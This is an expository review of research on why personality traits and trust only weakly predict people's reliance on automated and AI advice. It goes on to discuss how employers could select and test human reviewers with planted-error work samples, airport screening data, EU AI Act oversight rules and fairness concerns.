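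People's trust in automation only weakly predicts how much they rely on it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations between trust and how often people used automation or agreed with it. The average was .15, or 2% of the variance. Patton calls this a weighted average, but it matches the plain average of the listed correlations. Weighting them by sample size gives about .17. Half of that weight comes from Chien and colleagues' route-planning experiment, which appears in the list five times. Without it, the average is .10. In each case, trust explains between 1% and 3% of the variance.

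*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review that described a predisposition to trust as the most important user characteristic behind automation bias. Patton's correlations give that claim little support, although they cover agreement with both correct and incorrect advice.

The system may also affect people's behaviour less than it affects their trust. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) report that making automation more accurate raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use of the automation.

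### Too few wrong answers to score people reliably

Luck in either of two scores weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. Its size depends on the reliability of each score, which runs from 0 if the differences between people are all luck to 1 if none of them are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the predictor × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between a trait and following wrong advice is .40, and the trait questionnaire has a reliability of .80. If the experiment has only four wrong-advice trials, the reliability of the outcome might be .40. The observed correlation would then be .40 × √(.80 × .40), or .23, and the trait would seem to explain 5% of the variance instead of 16%. More trials help because luck averages out:

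| Wrong-advice trials | Reliability of the outcome | Observed correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .40 | .23 | 5% |
| 12 | .67 | .29 | 9% |
| 40 | .87 | .33 | 11% |
| No luck in either score | 1 | .40 | 16% |

Many experiments are near the top of this table. The doctors in Hedman and colleagues' study saw three photographs with wrong advice, and the students in Skitka's study received six wrong directives. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave each participant 30 problems with an AI that was right 71% or 64% of the time, so about nine or eleven of its answers were wrong. But it measured overreliance only when a person's first answer differed from the AI's, so someone who had already chosen the same wrong answer on three of nine problems would have only six left to score.

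Adding trials with wrong advice makes either the experiment longer or the aid less realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right on 75% of cases, so a participant would need to judge 48 cases to see 12 wrong answers.

Discrimination is harder still to measure, because it is the difference between two rates and contains the luck in both. If the two rates are equally reliable and vary equally between people, the reliability of the difference is:

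(reliability of each rate − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice each have a reliability of .70 and correlate at .50, because some people accept more advice of any kind. The reliability of discrimination is then only .40, the same as for the four-trial outcome above.

Noise does not explain every weak result, though. In Leidheiser's thesis, accuracy on wrong-advice trials varied far more than luck would explain, enough to imply a reliability of about .84, yet working memory hardly predicted complacency. (Leidheiser did calculate complacency as a difference between two scores, so that measure was probably noisier.)

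Also, correcting for noise can raise a correlation only so much. Even if the measures behind Patton's average correlation of .15 were as unreliable as those in the four-trial example, the true correlation would be about .27, and trust would still explain only about 7% of the variance.

Researchers could test this explanation with existing data by correlating a trait with behaviour on a few of each person's wrong-advice trials, and then on all of them. If noise is the main problem, the correlation should rise about as much as the formula predicts.

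### Tasks that affect everyone alike

A task that misleads nearly everyone to the same degree is ideal for showing that automation bias exists but poor for showing who is prone to it. Suppose two tasks each have ten wrong-advice trials, and people follow the wrong advice 60% of the time on average in both. If people's underlying rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in the first task and 20 in the second, the reliability of their scores is about .10 in the first and .67 in the second. With the same trait and questionnaire as before, the observed correlation would be .11 in the first task and .29 in the second.

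A researcher testing a new warning label would prefer the first task. Its scores vary less, so an experiment could detect the same average effect with fewer than half as many participants. Much research on AI advice looks for average effects of this kind. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compares ways of improving reliance on language models, calculates its reliance measures for each condition across all participants, not for each person. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, which removes most of the differences in expertise.

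Traits may explain little because people behave too similarly in some tasks. This fits Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, where people who were immediately shown the AI's wrong suggestion hardly ever picked the right ingredient. But self-rated AI literacy also failed to predict who checked the chatbot's answers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where behaviour varied widely and most people checked either all of the answers or none. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to show that the same trait predicts behaviour better in tasks where people differ more, with the number of trials held constant.

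### General traits and particular decisions

Personality questionnaires measure general tendencies, while an experiment records how someone responds to one aid in one session. *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir's review of 127 studies, separates a lasting disposition to trust automation, which is a trait, from trust that depends on the situation and trust learned from experience, which are not. Trust in people may not carry over to machines either. *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated* reports correlations near zero between the two.

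Questionnaires predict answers to other questionnaires better than they predict behavior. In *Trusting the Machine*, the Big Five personality traits explained a moderate share of the variance in 114 students' propensity to trust AI. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, trust in AI correlated at .635 with positive attitudes to AI (40% of the variance), but neither measure was significantly related to how much an answer's source affected people's acceptance of it. That effect is also a difference between two rates, so noise may have hidden a relationship.

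Measures closer to the decision usually predict reliance better than personal traits do. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), people rated their confidence in each initial decision from 0 to 100. When their confidence was 20 points lower, they were about ten percentage points more likely to change the decision after seeing the AI's advice. Openness was the only Big Five trait associated with reliance, and the association was barely significant (*p* = .035).

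In Patton's review, trust also predicted how much people looked at the automation (average correlation −.31, or 10% of the variance) better than how often they used it. But this average comes from three correlations, two from the same 35 people and the third from six people. A measure can also predict behaviour because it measures nearly the same thing, which may be true of trust questionnaires that people fill in after the task.

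If mismatch is the problem, a general trait should predict a person's average behaviour across many aids better than their behaviour with any one aid. Suppose a trait correlates at .15 with how often people accept wrong advice from each of ten aids, and acceptance rates for any two of the aids correlate at .30. The trait would explain 2% of the variance for a single aid and 6% for the average of all ten. Testing ten aids would be laborious, but three or four would be enough to show whether the correlation rises as aids are added.

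### Situations that override traits

Psychologists call a situation strong when it pushes nearly everyone towards the same behaviour. Cautious and reckless drivers mostly stop at a red light, so their personalities predict little about whether they stop. An operator with too much work to check anything may also be in a strong situation. Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviewers considered cognitive overload the main obstacle to checking automation. Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's suggestion that trust matters less when people have little freedom to decide whether to use the automation.

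There is little direct evidence on the effects of workload. Patton found only three usable experiments that varied it. In one, trust in the automation and agreement with its alerts rose with workload. In another, people looked at the automated task less when they were busier, but their trust and reliance did not change. In the third, people looked at the task less and trusted the automation less when they were busier. Patton could not compare the correlations between trust and use at different workloads because too few studies reported them.

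The situation overrides personal traits only if it narrows the differences between people, and a large effect does not show that it has. Payment and feedback more than doubled how often Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers. But if such a change raised everyone's rate by the same amount, people would still differ as much as before, and their rates would correlate with their traits just as strongly.

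A proper test would randomly assign people to a strong or a weak situation, such as a short time limit or none, and compare how well the same trait predicted errors in each. It would need about 360 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from .30 to .10, and few experiments on automation bias are that large.

### Stability across tasks and over time

Personal traits cannot predict susceptibility to automation bias well if differences in susceptibility between people are not stable over time. If stable differences accounted for only 30% of the variance in people's errors, for example, no trait could explain more than 30%, however well researchers measured it.

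The best evidence that people have a consistent tendency to take advice comes from research on human advisers. In *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2017) asked students to estimate distances between European capitals and the weights of people in photographs. After each estimate, the students saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far they moved towards the advice. Someone who first guessed 1,000 km, saw 1,400 km and settled on 1,100 km moved 25% of the way, which is close to the average.

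Students who moved further on one task also tended to move further on the other. The correlation was .49 among 251 students in one study and .56 among 351 in the next, so the two tasks shared 24% and 31% of their variance. Random error in the scores weakens these correlations. If each task's score had a reliability of .80, the correlations without this error would be about .61 and .70.

Both tasks took place in the same session, however, so a student who was tired or in a hurry might have treated them alike that day. Feiyang Yu and colleagues' evidence that radiologists differ in how much AI helps them has the same weakness, since most of the radiologists read all their cases in one session. The students' score also measures acceptance of advice rather than the ability to tell good advice from bad.

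Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, tested the same 39 adults twice, two weeks apart. Participants predicted the results of 153 lotteries with two possible outcomes. For each lottery, they saw a chart of the true odds and a video of an adviser who might be trying to help or mislead them. The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if people keep the same scores and near 0 if their scores on one occasion don't predict their scores on the next. The correlation for how often people followed the advice was below .5, which Karvelis and colleagues class as poor.

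The tendency to take advice may still be stable. With 39 people, a correlation of .45 would have a 95% confidence interval of about .16 to .67. Each person also did one session during a brain scan and the other while wearing electrodes, and the change of setting may have made their behaviour less consistent.

Karvelis and colleagues estimated how much noise the task itself adds to their statistical model's measures by simulating participants whose tendencies never changed. This noise made the measures substantially less reliable, and practice made them slightly less so. Much of the remaining change was unexplained and may reflect how people felt on the day. The task still gave sensible results for the group as a whole, so a task can work well for studying people in general but poorly for telling them apart.

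Neither study used an automated aid, and the literature seems to lack comparable figures for following an aid's wrong advice. Chien and colleagues' data could show whether students who accepted more advice from one aid also accepted more from the other, but only one of the aids gave wrong advice. A full test would use two aids, each wrong on a good number of trials, on two occasions some weeks apart. Low correlations between the occasions, after correction for noise, would confirm that susceptibility is unstable. If the correlations were high, people would have a lasting tendency, and researchers would still need to find the traits behind it.

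### Small samples and selective reporting

Studies of traits are often small. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, had 171 adults play ten rounds of a card game in which they guessed whether the last card was higher or lower than the one before it. One group received suggestions said to come from an AI, another received suggestions said to be from earlier players, and a third received none. If the groups were equal in size, the AI group had 57 people.

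In a study of 57 people, a correlation must exceed about .26 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were .15, the study would have only about a 20% chance of finding a significant result. Any significant result in the right direction would also overstate the correlation by at least 70%. Small samples therefore help explain why studies disagree about which traits matter.

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* tested five personality traits, so its significant result for openness could easily be due to chance. If researchers emphasise whichever trait is significant, this selective reporting will make different traits seem to matter in different studies.

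Schultze and colleagues found links between personality and taking advice that did not hold up in later studies. In their first study, of 105 people, communion (warmth and concern for others) correlated at .22 with taking advice. They wondered whether this was a chance finding, and among 251 new participants the correlation was −.05. Agency (assertiveness and self-reliance) seemed more dependable, with correlations of −.16 and −.17 in the first two studies. But it had no significant correlation in a third study of 351 people, whose plan the researchers had registered in advance.

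Selective reporting, unlike noise, makes traits look more important than they are, so it cannot explain why the published correlations are low, and the true ones may be even lower. Preregistered studies that report every trait they measure would confirm this if they found smaller correlations on average than other studies.

### Weak traits or weak measurement

Measurement is clearly part of the problem, but Schultze and colleagues' second study suggests that it is not the main part, at least for accepting advice. The extent to which students moved towards the advice on one task explained 24% of the variance on the other, while the personality trait of agency explained about 2% on each task. Chance variation in the advice-taking scores lowers both figures, so it cannot explain the gap between them. The students seem to have had a fairly consistent tendency to take or ignore advice, and the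 personality questionnaire captured little of it.

The comparison somewhat favours behaviour as a predictor, because the two tasks had the same format and took place in the same session. It also used human advisers and covered only two personality traits. A test of ability or knowledge might predict susceptibility better, as the difference between early-stage and advanced radiology residents suggests.

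Researchers have rarely measured discrimination with enough trials to rank individuals reliably, so they cannot yet tell whether traits fail to predict it or the scores are too noisy to predict.

### Small correlations over many decisions

A trait that is a weak predictor of one person's behavior can still make a noticeable difference over many decisions. Suppose people follow 50% of wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a trait correlates at .15 with resisting it. Someone in the upper half on the trait has only a 55% chance of being in the more resistant half. But the upper half would follow about 47.6% of wrong advice on average, and the lower half 52.4%. If each half received 100,000 pieces of wrong advice, the upper half would follow about 4,800 fewer of them.

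This is a benefit only if the trait helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice. If the aid is right 80% of the time, each half would also receive 400,000 pieces of correct advice. If the upper half's acceptance rate were lower by the same 4.8 percentage points for all advice, correct or wrong, it would also reject about 19,000 more pieces of correct advice than the lower half.

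## Choosing human reviewers who resist wrong AI advice

Personal traits only weakly predict who will notice when an AI system is wrong. An employer hiring people to check the system's output can instead test applicants' abilities, or ask them to review a batch of cases that includes some wrong advice. Psychologists call the second kind of test a work sample, because applicants do part of the job.

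### Questionnaires, ability tests and work samples

Questionnaires are cheap, but applicants can easily fake their answers. Someone applying for a monitoring job who sees the statement "constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" can tell which answer the employer wants. Even when people have no reason to lie, the scales for complacency and trust predict behaviour poorly.

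Ability tests, such as recalling letters, are harder to fake because people can't deliberately score above their ability. In monitoring simulations, however, these tests predicted overall task performance better than they predicted who would miss the automation's mistakes.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how well different tests predict overall job performance. Many of its estimates are lower than those in an influential 1998 review. People who get hired are usually more alike than the applicants were, which weakens the correlations between test scores and performance among employees, and earlier researchers had overcorrected for this.

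| Predictor | Correlation with job performance, 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Variance explained, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of job knowledge | .48 | .40 | 16% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | 11% |
| General mental ability | .51 | .31, later .23 | 10%, later 5% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | 4% |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | under 1% |

Job-specific tests generally predicted performance better than tests of general abilities or personality. Work samples were also fairly dependable, with an expected correlation of at least .21 in about nine out of ten settings. But these figures cover all sorts of jobs, few of which involve checking an AI.

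The closest evidence on automation comes from an air traffic simulation by Griffiths and colleagues, in which a test of manual skill predicted how well people handled automation failures. That test was in effect a work sample without the aid. A work sample with the aid should predict this even better, since it also measures how people respond to advice, but nobody seems to have validated one for hiring.

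### Building a test with planted errors

An employer could build such a test in five steps:

1. Collect past cases for which an audit, a laboratory test or a panel of specialists has established the right answer.
2. Attach right advice to most of the cases and wrong advice to the rest. The wrong advice should consist of mistakes that the system has really made, including problems it failed to flag.
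3. Have applicants decide each case with the information and time they would have in the job.
4. Record how often each applicant follows the right advice and how often they follow the wrong advice.
5. Some months later, check whether the scores predict how the same people handle new cases at work.

The second step involves the same compromise as in experiments, between a realistic error rate and a test of manageable length. At two minutes per case, an applicant would need almost 27 hours to see 40 pieces of wrong advice from a system that is right 95% of the time, but less than seven hours if it is right 80% of the time. However, people are better at finding things that occur often, so someone who catches errors when one in five pieces of advice is wrong may miss them when only one in 20 is.

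Applicants also know they are taking a test. A work sample shows how well they can check advice when a job depends on it, which may differ from how well they check it during routine work a year later. This is one reason for the fifth step.

The follow-up can also make a good test seem less predictive than it is. Suppose scores correlate at .50 with later performance among all applicants, but the employer hires only the top 20%. Those hired all have high scores, so the correlation among them would be only about .26. An employer can avoid this problem by first giving the test to its existing reviewers, whom it hired before using the test.

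### Scoring both kinds of advice

Counting only the errors applicants catch would reward people who reject all the advice. Suppose four applicants each judge 200 cases with two possible answers, and the advice is right on 160.

| | Accepts everything | Rejects everything | Cautious | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 160 | 0 | 96 | 144 |
| Wrong advice rejected (errors caught) | 0 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
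| Correct answers | 160 | 40 | 132 | 172 |
| Discrimination | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points | 60 points |

Ranking applicants by errors caught puts the one who rejects everything first, even though that person gets 160 cases wrong. Ranking them by discrimination correctly puts the discerning applicant first, but it gives the same score to the people who accept and reject everything, although the one who accepts everything gets four times as many cases right. An employer therefore needs both rates and an estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake does. The cautious applicant would be a better choice than the discerning one only if following a piece of wrong advice did more than six times as much harm as rejecting a piece of right advice.

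*EduPanel* (2026) is a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

Some formulas that combine the two rates can also mislead. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) used instructions to change how readily 31 airport security officers called a bag suspicious. Two widely used scores, *d′* and *A′*, fell when the officers did so more readily. An employer that ranked applicants by either score might therefore mark someone down for being cautious.

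### What airports have learned

Airport security has long used both hiring tests and planted errors with the screeners who search X-ray images for weapons. The research described here did not involve AI advice, so it is evidence about the testing methods but not about resistance to automation bias.

According to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, many European airports test applicants' visual abilities. In one such test, the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, people see 256 images of bags for four seconds each and decide whether each contains a gun or a knife. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) reported that 86 working screeners' scores correlated at .41 (95% confidence interval about .22 to .57; 17% of the variance) with how well they detected planted threats over 17 months. Scores on a second test, which covered every kind of prohibited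 item, correlated at .54 (29% of the variance).

The second test was closer to the job and predicted performance better, but it requires knowing what things like explosives look like on an X-ray, which applicants don't usually know before training. Sackett and colleagues likewise note that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit jobs in which people learn the skills after being hired. An employer could use a work sample to choose among qualified radiologists, but for beginners it would need to use an ability test or train them before selecting.

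Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners whom their employer had hired using the object recognition test with 453 it had hired earlier without the test. The first group did much better on the test of prohibited items. The published statistics imply that the hiring method accounted for about 28% of the variance in scores, but only 7% after adjustment for age and experience. Even the 7% is uncertain, because the first group had about one year's experience and everyone in the second had at least two, so the adjustment relied on guessing how one group would have done with the other's experience.

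Two of the three researchers later had a commercial interest in the result. CASRA, which offers the test, lists Schwaninger as its chairman and Hardmeier as its director in its newsletter *Science Security* (2018). In a data sheet, CASRA (2019) claims that people with strong visual abilities generally achieve "a 20% higher level of threat detection performance" than operators hired without such an assessment. Validation by researchers with no stake in the test would be more convincing.

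Airports also test screeners after hiring them. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of a small share of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they found the weapons. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these planted threats, shown to 728 screeners over four years. On average, a screener had to see 125 threats for the scores to reach a reliability of .70, 214 for .80 and 481 for .90. The researchers recommend at least .80 when a score has consequences for the screener. By the same formula, 40 threats would give a reliability of only about .43, because most screeners found most of the threats and so their scores differed little. An employer cannot know how many wrong-advice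 cases its own test needs until it has tried the test and seen how much people's scores vary.

The scores predicted performance with real objects. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of the items. A screener one standard deviation better at finding planted threats would be expected to find about 85%.

The airport data have two weaknesses that a test of AI reviewers should avoid. The system had no usable record of false alarms, so screeners could improve their scores by calling more bags suspicious. Some planted images were also unconvincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated such images. Based on their ratings, 34% of the images contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, rising to 65% when the weapon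 had been added to loose items in a tray. A screener may learn to recognise a badly added gun without getting better at finding real ones, and a reviewer may do the same with invented AI mistakes.

Other occupations use selection tests too, and *Impact of Spatial Orientation Ability on Air Traffic Conflict Detection* describes psychological testing of air traffic control applicants as commonplace. *The Role of General and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Predicting Performance* reports that aviation knowledge strongly predicts the performance of US Air Force pilots and air battle managers. However, success in training or in the job as a whole differs from catching an automated system's errors. Research on the aptitudes that drone operators need has the same limitation, since most of it measures overall performance in simulations.

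### How much selection can gain

The expected benefit of a test depends on how well it predicts performance and how selective the employer can be:

average gain = correlation × average test score of those hired

If test scores follow a normal curve, the top 20% of applicants score an average of 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Hiring them would therefore raise average performance to 0.28 standard deviations above the average applicant's if the test correlates at .20 with performance, and to 0.70 above if it correlates at .50.

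| Share of applicants hired | Gain with a correlation of .20 | Gain with a correlation of .50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.88 |

Suppose applicants' discrimination averages 30 percentage points with a standard deviation of 15. Hiring the top 20% of scorers would raise the average among hires to about 34 points with the weaker test and 40 or 41 with the stronger one.

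These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that performance rises in a straight line with test scores, that the best applicants accept the job, and that the correlation is as high among real applicants as it was in the research. Applicants faking their answers could reduce the correlation, as could a change in the AI system. The employer also has to test five applicants for every post. A hospital that wants its existing radiologists to use a new AI system has almost nobody to choose between, so it would gain very little.

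Feedback can help all reviewers, including those already in the job. The payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment raised discrimination by 27 points, more than twice the gain expected from the stronger test under the assumptions above. But those participants were solving puzzles online and had little reason to try hard beforehand, so professional reviewers would probably gain less. Instruction alone is less promising, since He and colleagues' tutorial did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

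An employer can do both, although success with one may reduce the benefit of the other. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, differences between screeners shrank as average detection rose. The rise may have come from experience, training, better hiring or familiarity with the planted images, and the data cannot separate these causes. Choosing the best screeners matters less once nearly all of them do well.

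### Testing people who oversee AI

The EU AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk AI systems to have the necessary skills, training and authority, as *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already cover, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

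It is less clear how an employer would show that its overseers have those skills. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two approaches. An auditor could work through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs", or researchers could observe whether overseers detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can complete it even if its overseers catch no errors. Observation is expensive, and the organisation may have to repeat it when the AI or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer.

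Much of the guidance focuses on reviewers' skills and training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning oversight, asks organisations to describe their overseers' abilities, and gives the example of a hiring manager trained to assess applicants and use the AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. But a trained person may still not check the AI's output. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK data protection regulator (ICO) gives the example of a recruiting manager who has learned to review every score but only glances at low-scoring candidates before rejecting them.

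ICO's *Human review* suggests something closer to planted errors, "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful. An organisation that plants wrong advice in live work would have to intercept the resulting decisions before they affected anyone, much as the airport software removes the fictional weapon and has the screener look at the bag again.

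Quick, decisive work is a poor sign of good judgement, which limits the use of employers' existing work records for choosing reviewers. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) analysed six months of work by 483 bookkeepers who confirmed or corrected an AI's classification of financial transactions. It scored each bookkeeper's work for each client on speed, consistency and how rarely the bookkeeper revised earlier decisions. Among those who rarely revised, the ones whose corrections a colleague usually overturned scored higher (76.2) than those whose corrections usually stood (70.1). About 99% of corrections stood at every length of service, so the study does not support choosing reviewers by seniority.

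Sinha and Pandey, who are affiliated with the company behind the software, emphasise that only 5.2% of the first group's corrections stood, compared with 99.2% of the second group's. A large gap was inevitable because they formed the groups by this measure. If about 99% of all corrections stood, the first group must have made very few, probably no more than about four per bookkeeper and client on average, so some of its members may just have been unlucky.

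More seriously, the measure ignores wrong classifications that a bookkeeper confirms. Someone who accepted every mistake the AI made would have no corrections for a colleague to overturn. An employer can use ordinary records to identify people who wrongly override the AI, but needs cases with known answers to identify those who wrongly accept its advice.

### Fairness

A test can be a useful predictor and still exclude one group much more than another. Sackett and colleagues report the average difference between the scores of White and Black test-takers for each kind of test. If scores in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, these differences imply the following pass rates when the employer sets the pass mark so that 20% of White applicants pass:

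| Test | Average gap, in standard deviations | Black applicants who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge | 0.54 | 8% |
| Work sample | 0.67 | 7% |
| General mental ability | 0.79 | 5% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | −0.07 | 22% |

The questionnaire has the smallest gap but predicts performance least well. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* re-examines this trade-off for tests of general mental ability, because older estimates of their validity were too high. An employer that gives such a test less weight may therefore lose less accuracy than researchers used to think. The gaps are averages over many jobs, and the gap for a planted-error test might be larger or smaller, so an employer would have to measure it. Rejected applicants can practise for work samples and knowledge tests, but they can do little in the short run to change their general mental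 ability or personality.

Screening by personality also risks discriminating against people with disabilities. Rusconi, Ferri and colleagues (2015), in *XRIndex*, found that people who reported more attention to detail were more accurate at finding threats in X-ray images of luggage, and they developed a new questionnaire for choosing screeners. The original attention score comes from a questionnaire on autistic traits. A high score would help an applicant here, but an employer using such questions would be collecting disability-related information, and another job might favour low scores. Applicants might also exaggerate to get the job, an incentive the research volunteers didn't have.

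Rejecting people because of their age would be even harder to justify. Differences in how older and younger adults use automated aids are inconsistent, and many countries restrict hiring by age. A test can also screen out older people even if nobody is asked their age. In Pak and colleagues' diabetes experiment, a tight time limit would have failed many older adults for being slow, although they were at least as accurate as the students. Such a limit is reasonable for a screener who has only seconds to clear each bag, but not for a reviewer who has all afternoon to read a file.
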